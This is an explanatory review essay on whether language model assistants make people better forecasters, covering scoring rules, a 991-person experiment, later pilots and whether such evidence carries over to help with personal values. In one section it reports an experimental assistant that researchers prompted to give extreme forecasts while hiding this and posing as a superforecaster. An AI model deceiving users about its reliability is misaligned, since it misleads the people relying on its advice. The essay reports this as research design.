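# Language Model Assistants as Tested Aids to Human Forecasting, and Whether the Tests Justify Similar Help with Values

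## What does it mean to validate an AI assistant on forecasts?

Judgmental forecasting is the use of human judgment to estimate future quantities or the probabilities of future events, such as the number of barrels in the US oil reserve at the end of December or the probability that inflation passes a certain level within a year. Statistical forecasting instead extends a past series of data by formula. A judgmental forecaster reads the news, looks up how often similar things have happened, and settles on a figure. Some people are much better at this than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a research programme built on forecasting tournaments, found amateurs who beat both their peers and many professionals and stayed ahead for years. Tetlock called them superforecasters.

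More recently, researchers have let forecasters consult a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Forecasters can ask it for past frequencies, objections, or a numerical estimate, and then they enter their own forecast. A language model in this role is a forecasting assistant. Validating one means showing by measurement that people forecast better with it than without it. Forecasting is unusually well suited to this kind of test because the outcomes eventually become known.

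### Questions that resolve

Scoring a forecast requires a question with a definite answer, and such questions are harder to write than they seem. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, tell writers to define every term, name a published source that will settle the question, set a date, and plan for the source disappearing. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle.

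The guidelines also include the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because people with a perfect view of 2050 would still argue about what counts as decline. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. Each of these can resolve, meaning that its outcome becomes known and forecasts of it can be scored, though people could still argue about whether the outcomes add up to "decline".

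Questions about future events have a further advantage over exam questions. A model may do well on a published exam because its training data contained the answers. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Augmented Predictions* that the answer to a question about next month is unavailable to the person, the model and the experimenter when the forecast is made. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same principle in *ForecastBench*, a standing public test of forecasting systems that contains only questions with no known answer on the day the forecasts are due.

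Forecasts on open questions can't be scored until those questions resolve. Researchers who don't want to wait run a backtest, in which they give a model questions that have already resolved but whose outcomes it supposedly does not know. Backtests risk leakage, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can happen. The material supplied to the model may contain information from after the forecast date, or the model's training data may already include the result.

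### Scores and honest probabilities

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here f is the forecast, o the outcome and N the number of questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. Suppose someone makes three forecasts:

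| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will the rail strike end by Friday? | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will the bill pass this session? | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.49 divided by 3, or about 0.163. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so this forecaster did better than that. Someone who leaned the same way on each question but rounded to certainty (100%, 0%, 100%) would have been right twice out of three and scored 0.333, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

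Glenn Brier designed the score to impose that penalty on false certainty. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks under existing schemes by "playing the system", or announcing something other than what they thought would happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives them no reason to do this.

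The algebra is short. Suppose you believe an event has probability p and you report q. Your expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and your forecast doesn't affect it. The second is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. So if you believe 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score proper when reporting what you believe gives the best expected score. If the score were the gap between probability and outcome without squaring, you would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating would improve your expected score.

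A proper score does not guarantee honest forecasts if the prize is badly designed. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a World Cup prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculations gave, to protect the lead. Forecasters in second or third place have the opposite temptation, since a wild guess is their best hope of winning. Schoenegger and colleagues dealt with this by drawing their prize winners at random from the ten best scorers.

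Some questions ask for a quantity instead of a probability. The simplest measure for these is absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the true value. If you predict 12,000 arrivals and 15,000 people arrive, your error is 3,000. Schoenegger and colleagues used questions of this kind in an experiment with 991 participants. They divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors on the same question, because errors in people, dollars and flights can't be meaningfully averaged together.

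Calibration is a separate property, and the Brier score only partly measures it. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, so they were overconfident. Their forecasts were still informative, since it rained only 7% of the time when they put the chance below 20%.

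A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless. In a smaller set of ten forecasts that Brier worked through, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet days from dry ones, scored better, at about 0.095. (Brier's paper adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so its figures are twice as large.) A good score therefore requires both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not.

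Telling skill from luck also takes many questions. Suppose each event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster leads by 0.01 per question on average, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It therefore takes well over 300 independent questions for the expected lead to reach two standard errors, the usual statistical threshold. Pooling results from other tournaments doesn't solve this problem. As MacKay notes, scores from tournaments with different events can't be compared fairly, because some sets of events are harder to predict.

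### Three different things to test

"AI is good at forecasting" can refer to three different measurements. Researchers can score the probabilities the model gives on its own, the forecasts people make alone, or the forecasts people make while using the model. Only the third measurement validates an assistant, ideally in an experiment that randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model and gives everyone the same questions.

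Most of the headlines concern the first. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model they tested. By July 2026, the leading systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. These results leave open what happens when an ordinary person asks a chat assistant about a rail strike.

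A medical study shows that language models can do well when tested alone and still not help the people who use them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the full descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. They did worse than the control group, most of whom used an internet search or what they already knew.

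The transcripts show where information was lost between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out part of the information the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and users often failed to carry the correct suggestion into their final answer. Simulated participants, played by another language model, did not reproduce the failure well, so the testing has to involve people.

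It also seems that an assistant can be bad at forecasting and still help people forecast. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, one assistant was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore past frequencies. When asked directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in a given month, it gave a forecast that was 471% too high. Yet the people who used it were more accurate overall than a control group that used a weaker model, which gave no forecasts.

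The average can also hide large differences among people who use models. In the pilot study reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), models alone averaged a Brier score of 0.055 and people alone 0.147, while people with models ranged from 0.038 to 0.317 depending on how they worked with the models.

Research on a much wider range of tasks has found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons where the researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations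 of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a similar shortfall. In that review, the combination did better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

So an assistant can improve its user's forecasts and the user can still be less accurate than the assistant alone. If accurate forecasts are all you want, that is a reason to remove the human. It is much less clear what removing the human would mean when the question is what that human cares about. For help with values, the most important evidence is about people using the model, and there is less of it than there is about models alone.

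### Questions that nothing resolves

Value reflection is thinking through what you care about or believe is right, to reach a better-considered judgment. For example, suppose you inherit $20,000. Your brother is behind on his rent, and a charity would spend the money on people you will never meet. How much should you give to each?

Parts of this are ordinary forecasting, such as how likely your brother is to be back on his feet within a year, or how many people the charity will reach with its next $10,000. Those forecasts can be checked against what happens, and an assistant with a good forecasting record could reasonably help with them. But even with both answers, you might not know what to do, because you would still have to decide how much more a brother's claim weighs than a stranger's.

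The clairvoyant can see the rent paid, the charity's accounts, and the look on your brother's face, but whether you gave the right amount is not an event they can see. Breaking the vague question into measurable ones does not solve this, because deciding which measurements count, and for how much, is the judgment you were trying to make.

"Will I say in five years that I gave too little?" is a good forecasting question, but predicting your regret is different from judging whether you are giving too little. Your later self might be wiser, but might also just be poorer, or have come to agree with whatever the assistant kept suggesting. A more demanding standard is reflective endorsement, a person's approval of a judgment after informed and careful thought. Even that approval is not an outcome in the way last month's inflation figure is, because the assistant can't have changed the figure but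 may have shaped the thinking that led to the approval.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) discusses this difficulty in a related setting. They wanted to know whether people could judge debates between AI systems well enough for the truthful side to win, including on questions about values. Their ideal answer to such questions was the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the knowledge in the world, and unlimited time to think, though they doubted that this is well defined for actual humans and expected disagreements to remain even then. They also recognized that no one can measure whether a debate reached the right answer without an independent source of truth. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and working up to value-laden ones, and they took superforecasters as a model for finding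 and training good judges. They left open whether skill at judging in one domain carries over to another.

The same question arises for assistants. Transfer means that reliability measured on one kind of question carries over to another. It is tempting to infer that, because a language model assistant made people more accurate on questions whose answers could be checked against events, people can rely on similar help in working out what they value, where no such check is possible. That inference depends on transfer.

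## Do people forecast better with a language model assistant?

Whether a forecasting assistant's benefit carries over to values depends partly on how large the benefit is and what causes it. The main evidence is a November 2023 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues. People who used a strong language model made errors about a quarter smaller than people who used a weak one, a gap too large to attribute to chance in how people were assigned to groups. The cause is less clear, because an assistant told to give bad advice helped about as much as one told to give good advice.

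### The design

The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant earned $5 and had a chance at one of three $100 prizes for accuracy. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Participants made their forecasts on November 21, more than five weeks before the questions resolved. There were six questions, and people could type any number they liked for each:

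- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, a US stock index, on December 29
- the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea across the Mediterranean in December
- the Bitcoin network's hash rate on December 31
- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on December 31
- the number of AI papers that would appear in December on a large online archive of research
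- the price of a US dollar in Russian rubles on December 30

Each participant also had a chat page that looked like ChatGPT. They had to send at least one message, and after that they could use it as much as they wanted, up to an undisclosed limit of 25 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants.

The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, with a long system prompt telling it to act as a superforecaster. The prompt told the model to find a class of similar past events, start from the usual frequency or amount in that class, adjust for what was different about the present case, give the best arguments on both sides, and give a range around its estimate. It also listed Tetlock's "ten commandments" of forecasting, such as breaking a problem into tractable parts.

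The "noisy" assistant was the same model with nearly the opposite instruction. This one described the model as "a biased forecaster with a track record of terrible predictions". It told the model to form an extreme personal view, ignore base rates and contrary evidence, admit no uncertainty, and land far from any historical trend. The model also had to hide all of this and try to convince people that it was a superforecaster. (In the first version of the paper Schoenegger and colleagues called this assistant "biased", which is arguably the better word. When they put the six questions to it directly, it came out too high on every one.)

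The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model, prompted with a short instruction to be helpful and the line "You do not provide forecasts at all."

GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access in the experiment, and its training data ended in April 2023. Someone who asked it about migrant arrivals in December got an answer based on figures at least seven months old.

The researchers decided in advance to exclude anyone who failed an attention check or never used the chat page. This removed 161 people and left 991. The results therefore describe people who use an assistant when they have one. The paper doesn't break the exclusions down by group.

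### Where the 24% and 28% come from

For each question, the researchers trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, divided the errors by the standard deviation of the control group's errors, and then capped anything still beyond three standard deviations. A score of 1 therefore means an error as large as the control group's standard deviation on that question.

Averaged over all six questions, the control group scored 0.89, users of the superforecasting assistant 0.68, and users of the noisy assistant 0.64. The headline percentages are the reductions relative to the control group:

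(0.89 − 0.68) / 0.89 ≈ 0.24

(0.89 − 0.64) / 0.89 ≈ 0.28

The superforecasting assistant's advantage was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28), and the noisy assistant's was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.32). The difference of 0.04 between the two is well within chance. Scores still varied widely within each group, and a person's group and a rough measure of their forecasting skill together explained only about 7% of the overall variation.

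The 24% figure is a reduction in an average of rescaled errors, so it doesn't mean that a typical forecast of the ruble moved 24% closer to the truth. The results for each question, shown in the table below, are more informative. The first three columns of figures give the groups' mean errors, and the last two give each assistant's error when the researchers asked it for its own forecast.

| Question | Control group | Superforecasting group | Noisy group | Superforecasting assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone |
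| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transportation index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrant arrivals | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Dollar in rubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

Each assisted group beat the control group on five of the six questions. Users of the superforecasting assistant did slightly worse than the control group on the Bitcoin question, and users of the noisy assistant did worse on the ruble question. The two assisted groups each did better than the other on three questions.

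### The Bitcoin question

The hash rate is the total computing power of the Bitcoin network. Participants had to forecast it in terahashes per second, a unit unfamiliar to most people, and the true figure was in the hundreds of millions. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some participants entered something like Bitcoin's price in dollars, which was then in the tens of thousands. The median forecast among users of the noisy assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which made it much more accurate.

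We can roughly estimate the typical participant's error on the Bitcoin question. The researchers report the average of the six median errors with and without this question. For the control group, those averages are 0.55 and 0.15, so the median error on the Bitcoin question must be 6 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.15, or about 2.6. The same calculation gives about 2.6 for the superforecasting group and 1.1 for the noisy group. A score of 2.6 probably means a forecast missed by the entire true value. When the true value is in the hundreds of millions, forecasts of 40,000 and 4 get about the same score.

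When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the superforecasting assistant's figure was 49% too low and the noisy assistant's was 57% too high. Anyone who had copied either figure would have comfortably beaten the typical member of the control group. So participants seem to have used the figure more often when the noisy assistant supplied it. Schoenegger and colleagues say they are unsure why. The instruction to be persuasive and admit no doubt may have made people more likely to adopt the figure.

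This question also has an outsized effect on the averages, accounting for 37% of the control group's total error and 51% of the superforecasting group's. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every question the same spread in the control group but not the same average, and nearly everybody was far off on this one.

Without that question, the mean errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 for the superforecasting group and 0.47 for the noisy group. Schoenegger and colleagues put the reductions relative to control at 41% and 29%. The superforecasting group also does better than the noisy group by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.024), as the researchers had predicted. But they chose this analysis after seeing the data, and even a little freedom in choosing which question to leave out could produce a p-value of that size. The analysis is sensible, but it needs a new experiment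 to confirm it.

### Why did bad advice help?

Confusion over the Bitcoin question could explain why the two assistants tied, but not why the noisy one helped at all. On the other five questions, its users still made errors 29% smaller than the control group's, even though the assistant's own forecasts were between 13% and 471% too high.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself accounted for much of the improvement. Both strong assistants would discuss figures and make predictions, and arguing with one may lead people to think harder about the number they enter. They also mention the assistants' statements of quantified uncertainty, but that can't explain the noisy assistant's effect because it was instructed to express no uncertainty.

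Some evidence from another experiment suggests that discussing a number with a model isn't enough by itself. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made numerical estimates, saw a language model's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers gave good and poor advice equally often. People relied on bad advice and ignored good advice, and on average their estimates did not significantly improve. If a second look at the number were what mattered, their estimates should have improved. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasting experiment allowed a longer conversation.

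A more mundane explanation fits the data better. The noisy assistant's errors were small compared with those of the worst human guesses. Its most inaccurate forecast, for migrant arrivals, was just under six times the actual number. A person who has no idea how many migrants arrive in a month, and who can enter any number, can be off by a factor of a thousand.

Averages are very sensitive to this. Suppose the true value is 100, and of ten people without help nine answer 90 and one answers 5,000. The average error is 499. Now give them all an assistant that says 150, and suppose they all copy it. The average error drops to 50, a reduction of 90%, although nine of the ten have become worse forecasters. (The trimming and capping in the real experiment would shrink this effect without removing it.)

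Something like this seems to have happened. The median error, which a few wild answers can't move, tells a different story from the mean. Over the five questions other than Bitcoin:

| Group | Mean error | Median error, averaged over questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Noisy assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The noisy assistant cut the mean error by 29% but nearly doubled the median error, so its typical user would have done better with the weak chatbot that refused to forecast. In a note to their question-by-question graphs, Schoenegger and colleagues attribute most of the noisy group's advantage to fewer answers at the trimming limit.

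The question about commercial flights shows the same thing. The noisy assistant's own forecast was 46% too high, yet its users had a mean error of 0.03, the lowest in the results. The most likely reason is that some enormous answers in the control group made the unit of measurement so large that being 46% too high counted as a very small error.

The results are better for the superforecasting assistant. Its users had a lower mean and a slightly lower median than the control group, although the difference in medians is within the margin of error. The assistant's two largest errors, on the hash rate and on AI papers, were both underestimates, as you'd expect from a model with old data on growing quantities. But much of its benefit probably also came from keeping people's forecasts in the right range.

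How the assistants helped affects what the experiment can contribute to an argument about values. If they got people to deliberate, it is at least plausible that they would also help someone deliberate about what they owe a brother. But if they helped by supplying a rough magnitude, the benefit may not carry over, because nobody can look up how much a brother's claim outweighs a stranger's.

The chat logs could help settle this. Schoenegger and colleagues kept them and reported in the first version of their paper that participants asked both assistants for forecasts and discussed the answers. An obvious next step would be to compare each number an assistant gave with the number its user then entered, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

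The experiment also can't show whether the superforecasting instruction helped, because no group used GPT-4-Turbo with an ordinary prompt. The whole difference between the two assistants could come from harm done by the noisy instruction. A later test of models forecasting on their own, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), gives some reason to suspect this. Before correction for the number of comparisons, several prompts improved accuracy, including one that asked for reasoning from past frequencies, but a prompt written by a superforecaster reduced it.

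### Skill, difficulty and crowds

The researchers had three further hypotheses, and the experiment gave none of them consistent support.

The researchers expected weaker forecasters to benefit most, as studies had found with consultants, call-centre staff, programmers and law students. To measure skill, they first asked everyone for three probabilities: that US petrol would pass $4 a gallon before the end of the year, that an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike somewhere, and that Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the House. Participants also guessed the average answer other participants would give. The researchers classed the half who did best on the two tasks combined as higher-skilled.

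The assistants helped the higher-skilled and lower-skilled halves almost equally, with differences of 0.004 and 0.001. This does not establish that skill makes no difference to the benefit, because the skill measure did not reliably identify better forecasters. The higher-skilled half was only 0.06 more accurate on the main questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates also changed between versions of the analysis. In the first version, the higher-skilled half was significantly more accurate, by 0.10, and gained 0.09 less from the superforecasting assistant, although the difference in gain was not significant.

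The researchers measured difficulty by asking a random tenth of the control group to rate the questions. Migrant arrivals and the Bitcoin hash rate were rated hardest. The assistants' benefit did not differ significantly between these two questions and the other four, though the superforecasting assistant helped less on the hard questions and the difference was close to significant (p = 0.067). Without the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant helped significantly less on hard questions than on easy ones. But migrant arrivals was then the only hard question, and it was the one on which the noisy assistant's own forecast was furthest from the truth.

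The remaining hypothesis concerned crowds. The median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If everybody consults the same assistant, more of their errors may fall in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) therefore describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source that is always available. An assistant could then make each person more accurate but leave the group's forecast no better, or even make it worse.

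Schoenegger and colleagues used each group's median forecasts to test whether the assistants made the crowd less accurate. Over all six questions, the noisy group had the best average at 0.41 (lower is better), against 0.52 for the superforecasting group and 0.55 for control. Without the Bitcoin question, the order changed completely, and the noisy group was significantly worse than control. The researchers concluded that the results showed no clear pattern, but that the assistants did not consistently make the crowd less accurate.

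The test may not have measured the crowd's error, which is the distance between the median of its members' forecasts and the truth. The paper's description of the calculation suggests that the researchers instead took the median of the individual errors. If half the participants are 100 too high and half are 100 too low, the crowd's forecast can be exactly right while the median error is 100. If the researchers did use the median of individual errors, their figures describe the typical individual and do little to resolve the worry about crowds.

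### How far the result reaches

The most important limit is the choice of control group, which Schoenegger and colleagues gave a weak chatbot instead of nothing. They worried that people without a chatbot might rush through the questions, which would make the assistants seem helpful when their users had only paid more attention. They also thought the weak model gave no significant advantage over working alone, because it was about as good as what anyone could use for free.

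The first reason is a good one, but the assisted participants' model differed from the control group's in several ways. It was much more capable, it was willing to forecast, and it had detailed instructions. Any of these differences could explain the gain. Testing a version of GPT-4-Turbo that refused to give numbers would have separated the value of talking to a capable model from the value of getting its numerical forecast. That distinction also matters most for the puzzle about bad advice.

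These data also don't show how either assistant compares with no assistant. In the first version of their paper, Schoenegger and colleagues wrote that adding a human improved the model's poor forecasts beyond what the human would have achieved alone. The experiment couldn't show that, because no group forecast without an assistant. They dropped the sentence in the revision and listed the missing comparison among the study's limitations, adding that they thought an overall harmful effect unlikely. They may well be right, but such an effect can happen. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots did worse than people left to their usual methods. People without an assistant could also have found a recent value for most of these six quantities in a few minutes with a search engine, and for something like a stock index, a recent value is a hard forecast to beat.

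Six questions is also a very small sample of the things people forecast. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were 991 participants. They indicate that the gain would probably reappear if another thousand people answered the same six questions, but not that it would reappear on six new ones. A rough way to check that is to treat the questions as the sample and measure how much the gain varies between them. The interval for the superforecasting assistant's advantage then widens from 0.14–0.28 to about 0.02–0.40. For the noisy assistant, it runs from about −0.02 to 0.51, a range that includes zero benefit.

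All six main questions resolved within six weeks, and each asked for a single quantity rather than a probability. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an assistant improves people's calibration. Calibration may be the more useful skill for someone weighing an uncertain decision.

The researchers also trimmed extreme errors. The first version described this step as preregistered, but the revision disclosed that the original plan was to trim only the control group. The researchers trimmed all three groups instead, because otherwise a few outliers dominated the averages, and groups differed by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The new rule is fairer than the old one, which would have removed the most extreme answers from the control group but kept them in the other two. The main result also barely changed between versions, as the earlier means of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.60 give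 reductions of 23% and 27%. But the averages depend heavily on how extreme answers are handled, and the researchers settled on this rule after seeing the data. They don't report what the means would have been under the original plan.

Finally, the model is three years old. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than someone who answers 50% to every question, whereas the best systems today are roughly level with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's tests. A current assistant that can look up last week's migrant arrivals would presumably give much better figures. Whether people would gain more depends on whether they use those figures. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the benefit to grow as models improved, but warned that it might be temporary. They compared forecasting to chess, where they said adding a human partner gave computers an advantage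 from 1994 to 2004, before computers became much stronger than people.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment or an independent reanalysis of its data. The closest thing to a published critique is a remark in the survey by Xu and colleagues that the study doesn't isolate the mechanism behind the gain. Ming's pilot does include people working without any model, but with only 12 teams of three in that condition and 14 in the other, it is far too small to be conclusive. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) comes closest to a contrary result. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price and then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to each other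 improved.

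## When does the assistant help, and when does it mislead?

Executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price became less accurate, while people with a strong assistant in the 991-person experiment made smaller errors on average. The studies used different questions and models, but the difference in results may also come partly from how people used the advice. People can copy the model's figure, look for support for a figure they already had, or argue with the model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on how much these differences matter and how readily people follow a model that is wrong.

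### Copying, confirming and arguing

The most direct evidence is Ming's pilot study, published in July 2026. The 78 people in its main pool, about half of them students at Berkeley, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and each of the other 14 had one of four language models, ranging from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team forecast ten questions drawn from 30 live contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. Teammates discussed the questions, but each entered their own probabilities.

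Afterwards Ming sorted the 42 people who had a model into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" argued with it over several rounds. Ming multiplies Brier scores by 100, so a person who answers 50% to every question scores 25.

| Source of the forecasts | People | Brier score × 100 |
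| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who copied the model | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used it to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who argued with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own prices | – | 3.5 |

(Ming dropped one person whose recorded Brier score was negative. An average of squares can't be negative, so something had gone wrong with that record.)

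The people who looked for confirmation would have done better by answering 50% every time. The people who argued beat all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. Ming writes that they matched or beat the market, though their score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. According to the process notes, the people who argued focused on what might intervene or what the market might be missing, and left the data to the model.

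Across all styles, the 42 people who had a model averaged about 13.6, barely better than the 14.7 of people working alone. Nearly everything interesting in the pilot therefore depends on how people were sorted into styles, which is its weakest part. Ming classified people after the fact, and the paper doesn't report whether the person doing the sorting had seen the scores. People also chose for themselves whether to argue with the model. Those who did scored far higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking, traits that also went with better forecasts among people who had no model. Arguing may have made them accurate, or they may have been good forecasters who also like to argue.

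The samples are also small, with nine people in each of two groups. Teammates shared a model, a set of questions and a conversation. Nine people could be as few as three teams, yet the analysis counts them as nine independent results. The paper says that teams were "assigned" to work with or without a model, but it doesn't say that the assignment was random.

Two of the figures are also odd. People who really copied a model should score about as well as the model, but these people scored nearly twice as badly. The scores of people working alone also have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, even though different teams had different questions and luck over ten questions would normally move a score by several points. Ming mentions the low variance without explaining it, calls the findings preliminary, and plans a larger preregistered study.

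A separate pool of 30 people worked with a "Socratic" assistant, the weakest open model retuned to withhold answers and ask questions that prompt reasoning. Nine of them (30%) argued with it, compared with 21% in the main pool, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. Those nine did well, with a score of 4.2. The would-be copiers, with no answers to copy, scored 14.9, the same as people with no model. Almost everyone disliked the assistant, and satisfaction averaged between 1 and 2 out of 10. The lack of measurable benefit for would-be copiers matters for value reflection, where an assistant would presumably ask more than it answers.

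### When a second opinion adds something

There is a simple statistical reason why copying and arguing might give different results. Suppose your forecast is off by e₁, the model's is off by e₂, and you give the model's forecast a weight of w. Your combined error is

(1 − w)e₁ + w·e₂

A second opinion is most useful when it errs in the opposite direction from yours. If the true value is 100, your estimate is 120 and the model's is 90, the average is 105, which is closer than either. If the model's estimate is 125 instead, the average is 122.5, which is no better than your own estimate. Arguing with a model may help you find considerations you missed.

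Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that users rarely know how good the model is. They prove that someone who knew exactly how the model's forecasts relate to the truth could use any new information in them to improve their own forecasts. For someone who knows only that the model's forecasts are somewhat informative, giving them some small weight is guaranteed to help if the model's errors run opposite to the person's own. If the errors run the same way, such a weight exists only when the model is accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the overlap in their errors.

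GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human forecasters on ForecastBench questions, and the safe way of combining the two sets of forecasts left the error unchanged. For predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the forecasts cut the error by about 3%. Telling GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian lowered both correlations but improved the combined forecasts only slightly.

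The 0.96 probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who say 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss every outcome by the same amount in the same direction. The human forecasts in that dataset also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always saying 50%, which suggests something unusual about the data.

Scientific replication looks like a better place for people and machines to know different things. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, asked whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The replications had already happened but nobody had published the results. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so that a contract's closing price served as the market's probability. The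 team ran markets of software traders alone and markets that mixed software with people, and in economics, sociology and psychology it also ran markets of people alone. (The software was not a language model. It consisted of simple trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications.)

The paper concludes that mixed markets generally matched or beat the alternatives. By its measure, the average gap between price and outcome, they beat software alone in four of six fields. People alone did much better than the mixed market in psychology and much worse in sociology, and economics was practically a tie. But an unsquared gap is the kind of score that rewards exaggeration, and each field had only five studies. The paper prints the closing prices, so we can compute Brier scores for the 15 studies that all three kinds of market covered:

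| Market | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.24 |
| People and software together | 0.26 |
| Software alone | 0.26 |

None of the markets did much better than saying 50% every time, so the comparison between them doesn't mean much.

Another approach is to keep people from seeing the advice at all. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Because everyone decides independently, the AI's answer can't influence anyone else's. The tie-break makes sense when both people are estimating the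 same fact, but less so when you and a model disagree about what you owe your brother, since a stranger's vote wouldn't settle that.

### How far people follow a wrong answer

When people do see the advice, they rely on it heavily. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a forecasting game about running a city. They made a first forecast, saw numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When two AI sources gave advice, players gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight in their final one. Whether that is sensible depends on how good the advice is and whether people can tell good advice from bad.

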